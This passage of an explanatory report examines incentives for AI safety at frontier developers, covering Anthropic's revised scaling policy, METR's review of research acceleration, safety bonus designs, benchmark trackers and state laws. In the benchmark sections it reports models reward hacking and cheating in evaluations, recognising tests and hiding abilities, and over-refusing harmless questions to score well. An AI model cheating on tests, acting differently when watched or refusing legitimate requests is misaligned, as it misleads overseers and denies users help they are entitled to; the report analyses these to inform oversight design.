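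The study relies on people's accounts of their own work, and it didn't test whether a new incentive would change that work. It also covers companies that use AI in general. Developers of the most advanced models employ more safety specialists, so their product managers may have clearer guidance or be even more inclined to leave safety to someone else.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in September 2023 to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle.

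Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer had that commitment in its original form. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, argues that the company removed the only line in the policy that could have stopped a release. Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against. The critic also points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and several hundred times as much when it went public in 2026, so a pause had become far more expensive.

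Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the new policy to *Time* magazine by saying that a pause by one company wouldn't help anyone if its competitors carried on. *Time* also reported that the policy kept a narrower commitment: Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

A lone pause might leave the public no safer if a more careless competitor took the lead, and a company that knows it won't keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to leave it in the policy for show. But Anthropic could have made the same argument about competitors in 2023. The revision also replaced a condition that outsiders might have held the company to with its own leaders' judgements about its lead and the level of risk. Others can check the grades against the published goals if the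 goals are specific and the evidence is public.

The dispute continued when Anthropic went public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some safety advocates accused the company of abandoning its commitments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

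### An outside check on Anthropic's own score

The most thorough outside test of an AI company's safety measurements was also about self-improvement. Anthropic uses AI to help develop its next models, and this could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) explains that the company therefore set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring AI use throughout its own research.

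In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models hadn't reached the threshold. It then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to check. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main statistical evidence was that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

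In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give an early warning. The estimates are so uncertain and so close to the threshold that two careful assessors could have reached different answers from the same data.

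METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's review of the company's February report, objected that the argument overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it by itself. The review also said it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had relied on.

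Anthropic largely accepted the new findings. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He added that the company would publish its own analysis. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not concede that current models had met the threshold.

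Anthropic scored itself, as did the contractor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear sites, but Anthropic gave outsiders its data within weeks and let them publish their disagreement. METR takes no payment for this work. However, Scripps News reports that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, which it also needs for its other research.

The public can't repeat the check, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger the threshold is meant to address. But removing the evidence also protects a commercial advantage, and only people who have seen the removed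 passages can tell which reason applies to each. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

Press accounts of Anthropic's pay arrangements don't connect anyone's pay to this threshold. Even without a bonus, the company had a financial reason to conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold, because crossing it means doing expensive security and monitoring work sooner. A bonus for staying below the threshold would have strengthened that reason, and a bonus for having the security measures ready early would have weakened it.

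## What would a safety bonus at an AI company need in order to change the work?

Researchers have not tested a safety bonus at a company that builds advanced AI. Some facts about how these companies test and release models are on record, but any prediction of a bonus's effect there is inferred from other workplaces, such as hospitals, oil rigs and football factories. The inference is fairly reliable for work that staff repeat every week, but much weaker for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

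### The routines a bonus would have to reach

A safety bonus would need to change at least one of four routines: deciding when to release a model, testing it for dangerous abilities, reporting and fixing incidents, and dividing staff and computing power between safety research and other work.

The first two already exist on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. The policies METR first studied, in 2024, all set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, and committed the company to testing whether a model was approaching them. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the policies of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. A bonus would probably do little at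 a company where staff don't know who is allowed to stop a release.

Existing rewards may also favour release. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the research on product managers, quotes one who couldn't get promoted without launching a product, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Only 25% of the people surveyed had audited their AI tools, and 14% had tried attacking a system to find its faults. Both practices were more common where people reported clear incentives for responsible use. The research covers companies that use AI in general, so we can only infer that release managers at OpenAI or Anthropic face the same pressure.

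A bonus based only on released products would miss incidents that happen long before a release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026 were still in development or testing. They also cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments at this stage went wrong.

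There is less evidence on staff and computing power. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to add more than 100 others. Amodei describes the company's recent voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. It would be a better sign of change if safety research kept its share of computing power after a competitor released a stronger model, much as it is a good sign when a repair budget survives a weak year.

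### Incidents, repairs and tests

The number of incidents is a poor basis for a bonus. Serious incidents are too rare to score yearly, and staff will find more minor ones if they look harder or the company improves its monitoring. The people who classify incidents may also be the ones whose bonuses those incidents would reduce. Evidence from other industries on whether bonuses suppress injury reports is mixed, but a company can avoid the risk by publishing the number of incidents without paying anyone to lower it.

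The time staff take to fix a known fault is a more promising measure, because faults are frequent and staff can act on them. The fall in English hospital waits suggests a deadline would work, at least if the company has enough engineers. Staff could still game the measure by closing a report without fixing the fault, or by classing a serious fault as minor. Someone outside the team would have to rate each fault's severity and retest a random sample of repairs. The measure also has to give dangerous faults more weight. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems, but we can't tell from that number alone whether they included the most dangerous ones.

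A company could also pay a bonus for completing safety tests before release. This measure has little noise, since a test is either finished or not, but a hurried team could choose easy tests or make little effort to bring out a model's full abilities. The safety team should fix the list of tests in advance, and the results should arrive well before the planned launch, because late results are unlikely to stop it.

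Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, but a bonus for a favourable verdict would encourage the company to choose agreeable testers or limit what they see. A safer bonus would reward giving testers the agreed access and acting on their findings by a deadline, whatever the verdict.

Rival companies can also act as outside testers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged one OpenAI model better aligned than its own, so rivals don't always mark each other down. But Anthropic admitted that its test setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Both companies also tested models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them.

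### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that produces a score, so it seems the easiest measure to put in a bonus formula. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that language models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with the models' general ability. A company could therefore improve its safety score by building a more capable model, and present this as progress on safety. A bonus could allow for this by counting only the points above what the model's general ability predicts. If models of similar ability typically score 80 and the company's model scores 84, only the 4 extra points would count.

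Since then, models' behaviour during tests has become a problem as well. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in benchmarks for AI agents that let a model score well without doing the task. The most advanced models exploit such flaws, which is called reward hacking, without anyone training them to beat that particular benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's own capability evaluations. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model that cheats may appear to have a dangerous ability it lacks, while a model that recognises a test may not show one it has.

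Some scores can improve while the product gets worse. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic's models avoided making false statements in one set of tests by refusing to answer up to 70% of the time. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) guards against this by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. It gives a model one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. A bonus based on such a benchmark would need to use both scores.

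### What if pay depended on Gray Swan's tracker?

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, and the developers do not score their own models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings.

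Suppose an AI company based 20% of its executives' bonuses on this cheating rate. For a developer at 62.8%, the bonus might reward a real and badly needed improvement. For one at 0.8%, the bonus would depend more on chance. If Gray Swan ran each scenario ten times, 0.8% would be 2 runs out of 250, and two more cheating runs would double the rate. The rate could also depend on how the tasks are worded. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on four scenarios and found the results highly sensitive to changes in the prompt.

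The bonus would also give developers a reason to train their models on tasks resembling the 25 scenarios. A model might then stop cheating in those but keep cheating elsewhere. Gray Swan could keep its scenarios secret and replace them every year, though this would make it harder to compare results across years. Detecting the cheating is less of an obstacle. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting it in programming tasks, at least in clear cases.

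A board that could choose among the tracker's benchmarks might pick one its models already did well on, as companies tend to do with ESG metrics. Google would look bad on cheating but excellent on resistance to hidden malicious instructions, where attacks on two of its other models succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, the best results. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose model resisted hidden instructions worst, with attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time. Nvidia evidently didn't get a flattering result, but companies would have more reason to influence the tests if executives' pay depended on them.

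The tracker may be more useful as an independent check on whatever the bonus rewards than as part of the bonus itself. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top". Customers can use the results to choose a model, so the tracker may have some effect even if no board pays bonuses for better scores.

### A bonus for a release manager

A hypothetical release manager has a salary of $400,000, a target bonus of $100,000 and $2 million in company shares. Half of her bonus depends on releasing models on schedule and 5% on safety. Shortly before a release, her team needs another month to finish testing the model for one dangerous ability. In this example, the delay would lower the share price by 1%.

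Under a new plan, the company no longer pays a bonus for meeting the release date. It bases 30% of the bonus on safety work and the rest on how reliably the finished model performs. The recipient gets none of the safety part if she releases a model before staff have completed every test on the list, or while a serious fault is past its repair deadline.

| Effect of delaying rather than releasing | Old plan | New plan |
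|---|---|---|
| Bonus for meeting the date | −$50,000 | $0 |
| Safety bonus she keeps | +$5,000 | +$30,000 |
| Value of her shares | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Total | −$65,000 | +$10,000 |

Two thirds of the $75,000 improvement comes from ending the reward for speed, as the multitasking model would lead us to expect. Even under the new plan, the manager would do better by releasing the model if the delay lowered the share price by more than 1.5%.

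The safety team would write the list of tests, and an auditor would rerun a sample of them. Neither should report to the release manager or receive a bonus for the launch. The company would also have to treat a justified delay as good work when it decides promotions, because a promotion worth $100,000 a year would easily outweigh everything in the table.

The amounts are invented, and the claim that the new plan would change her decision is an inference. The football experiment in Sialkot supports it, since workers adopted a better cutting die once they no longer expected to lose money by using it. But a cutter could see at once whether the die saved material, whereas a release manager may never know whether the extra month prevented any harm.

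### Deferred shares for a chief executive

A chief executive has too much money in shares for a similar bonus to matter. Suppose an executive who didn't found the company has a target bonus of $1.5 million, with 20% of it based on safety. She also receives $20 million in shares every year. The company defers half of each share award for five years and can cancel it if an independent audit finds that the company broke its own published safety policy. After five years she has $50 million in deferred shares and $200 million in other shares, ignoring changes in the share price.

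| What depends on safety | Amount at stake | Share-price move worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| Safety part of the bonus, if scores range from 95% to 105% | $30,000 | 0.012% |
| Safety part of the bonus, paid in full or not at all | $300,000 | 0.12% |
| Deferred half of one year's shares | $10 million | 4% |
| Deferred shares from five years | $50 million | 20% |

If waiting for more safety work would lower the share price by 2%, she would lose $5 million by waiting, which equals a tenth of her $50 million in deferred shares. Waiting would therefore pay better only if releasing the model in breach of the policy raised her chance of losing all the deferred shares by more than 10 percentage points. If auditors rarely found breaches, even the risk of losing $50 million would have little effect.

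Under this design, the executive could avoid a breach by persuading the board to relax the policy. One remedy would be to judge each award by the policy in force when the company granted it, unless independent directors published their reasons for a change.

A safety bonus would do little to influence a founder with a fortune in shares. At Anthropic's offering price, a change of about 0.25% in the share price was worth $50 million to Dario Amodei.

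### Deferral, clawback and the power to delay

Deferred pay has an advantage over a clawback because the company still holds the money, as companies in the US Department of Justice's pilot programme found. A clawback is still useful for harm that appears after the shares have vested, as long as the contract names safety breaches, not just accounting restatements, as grounds for one.

Either penalty could encourage people to hide incidents if an incident alone triggered it. It would be better to penalise concealment and breaches of the safety policy, and to reduce the penalty for someone who reports a problem early.

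Someone with the power to delay a release can use it before any harm occurs, and the company doesn't need to score it. Anthropic has shown that a chief executive can use this power, at least over training. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. According to Diario TI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this was not a response to any incident. People lower down may not feel able to do the same. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not "gatekeepers" with independent authority. A company would therefore need to name the person who can stop a release, protect that person's pay and career, and back the decision when it costs money.

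Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes going further by requiring engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. Like doctors, they would have professional standards and police one another. An engineer who could lose a licence for approving an unsafe product might find it easier to resist pressure from an employer. But licensing could also become a formality, and it is still only a proposal for AI engineers, so there are no results yet.

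On the present evidence, a company should first remove launch bonuses and establish the power to delay launches. Deferred shares for senior executives can support those changes. An annual safety bonus is most useful for routine work, such as completing tests and fixing faults.

### Objections to paying for safety

People may hide incidents to protect their bonuses, which is a good argument against rewarding a low number of incidents. Some critics therefore oppose paying for safety at all, but the argument is weaker against paying for repairs or completed tests. The survey of American carpenters linked discipline, not prizes, to less reporting, so AI companies should worry at least as much about punishing people who report problems.

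A bonus might also lead staff who once tested carefully because it was right to do only what the plan paid for. No study has measured this at an AI company. Recorded care fell when British doctors lost their payments, which suggests that paid work may not continue without the money, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have cared more if they had never received the payments.

The survey of product managers suggests that conscience is enough to motivate some responsible work. About 80% had taken at least one responsible step, and incentives had no clear link with protecting private data or documenting how a system works. Incentives were linked with audits, bias testing and adversarial testing, which take more time and other people's help. A company might therefore offer no bonuses for the smaller steps and use its money and authority to support audits and testing.

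Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose a chief executive would lose $50 million in deferred shares if a catastrophe happened, and she halves the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. That raises her expected pay by only $250,000 a year, far less than the $5 million she would lose if the share price fell 2%. Deferring pay isn't enough by itself. It helps more if auditors can also cancel the shares for dangerous breaches of the safety policy that caused no harm, because they can find many more breaches than catastrophes. Someone still has to judge whether the policy covers the right dangers.

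Competition limits what any pay plan can do. In The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A board that fears losing customers may override a release manager even if it has designed her bonus well.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models part of this problem mathematically. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer's safety training reduces costly mistakes for all of them, but it can't collect the full benefit through its fees, so it may spend too little. Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies, which generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A legal minimum raises safety spending, although a very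 strict one could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The model covers mistakes such as bad legal advice, not catastrophic risks, so it supports common rules only by analogy.

AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on reducing that risk. Amodei accepted in his September 2026 essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

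### What state laws add

Three American states have passed laws that could make a safety bonus harder to fake, although the laws mainly concern disclosure, not pay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

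A deadline for reporting incidents makes it riskier for a manager to hide one for the sake of a bonus, and whistleblower protection makes a colleague more likely to reveal it. The fines may matter less, because the fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it went public.

Companies could still comply only on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and argues that a developer could similarly game a required risk report. Having two documents doesn't prove that either is for show, since lawyers may want narrower wording in a legal filing. But an auditor who checked only the filing might not learn whether staff follow the policy meant to govern their work.

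The audits in Illinois could therefore add the most, depending on what the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep, secure access to information that isn't public. It argues that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, and it proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. At the lowest level, a company might prepare for the auditors much as a factory prepares for an announced inspection.

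Regulators also need people who can judge the results. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds independent AI evaluation, argues that regulators have the authority to test advanced models but cannot yet test for the right risks. It warns that legal requirements produce the appearance of safety when regulators lack capacity. The charity has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the evidence on means–ends decoupling.

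### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

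The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's at every company developing the most advanced models. They could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, and Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision. In the September version of the plan, their job was to check whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

An evaluator working inside the company could see whether staff rushed the tests, whether a manager ignored a warning and whether anyone had ever stopped a release. This would fill the largest gap in the two invented pay plans. The evaluator's findings could also be used to decide whether deferred shares vest, but that would work only if the company couldn't choose, pay or dismiss the evaluator.

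Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld from evaluators some of what an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators can't see the contested evidence, their review may give outsiders more confidence than it should.

Critics disagree about whether the plan is too strict or too weak. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls it "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but businesses with small custom models can't. Amodei answers that the rules would apply only to the most advanced developers, so much depends on which developers the law counts as most advanced. The Hot Air opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that the likely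 evaluators are too close to Anthropic and its founders. Government evaluators, or private ones whom a regulator assigns and pays, would reduce that problem.

Others want much more. In September Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, while Representative Ted Lieu welcomed outside evaluators but said they would have limited effect if companies couldn't control their models. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes both. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, considers the proposed waiting periods too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so companies might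 "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Better evaluators can't solve this problem, because even an honest inspector with full access can only apply the tests that exist.

Charlie Bullock, of the policy institute LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported did none of what the essay recommends. He proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.
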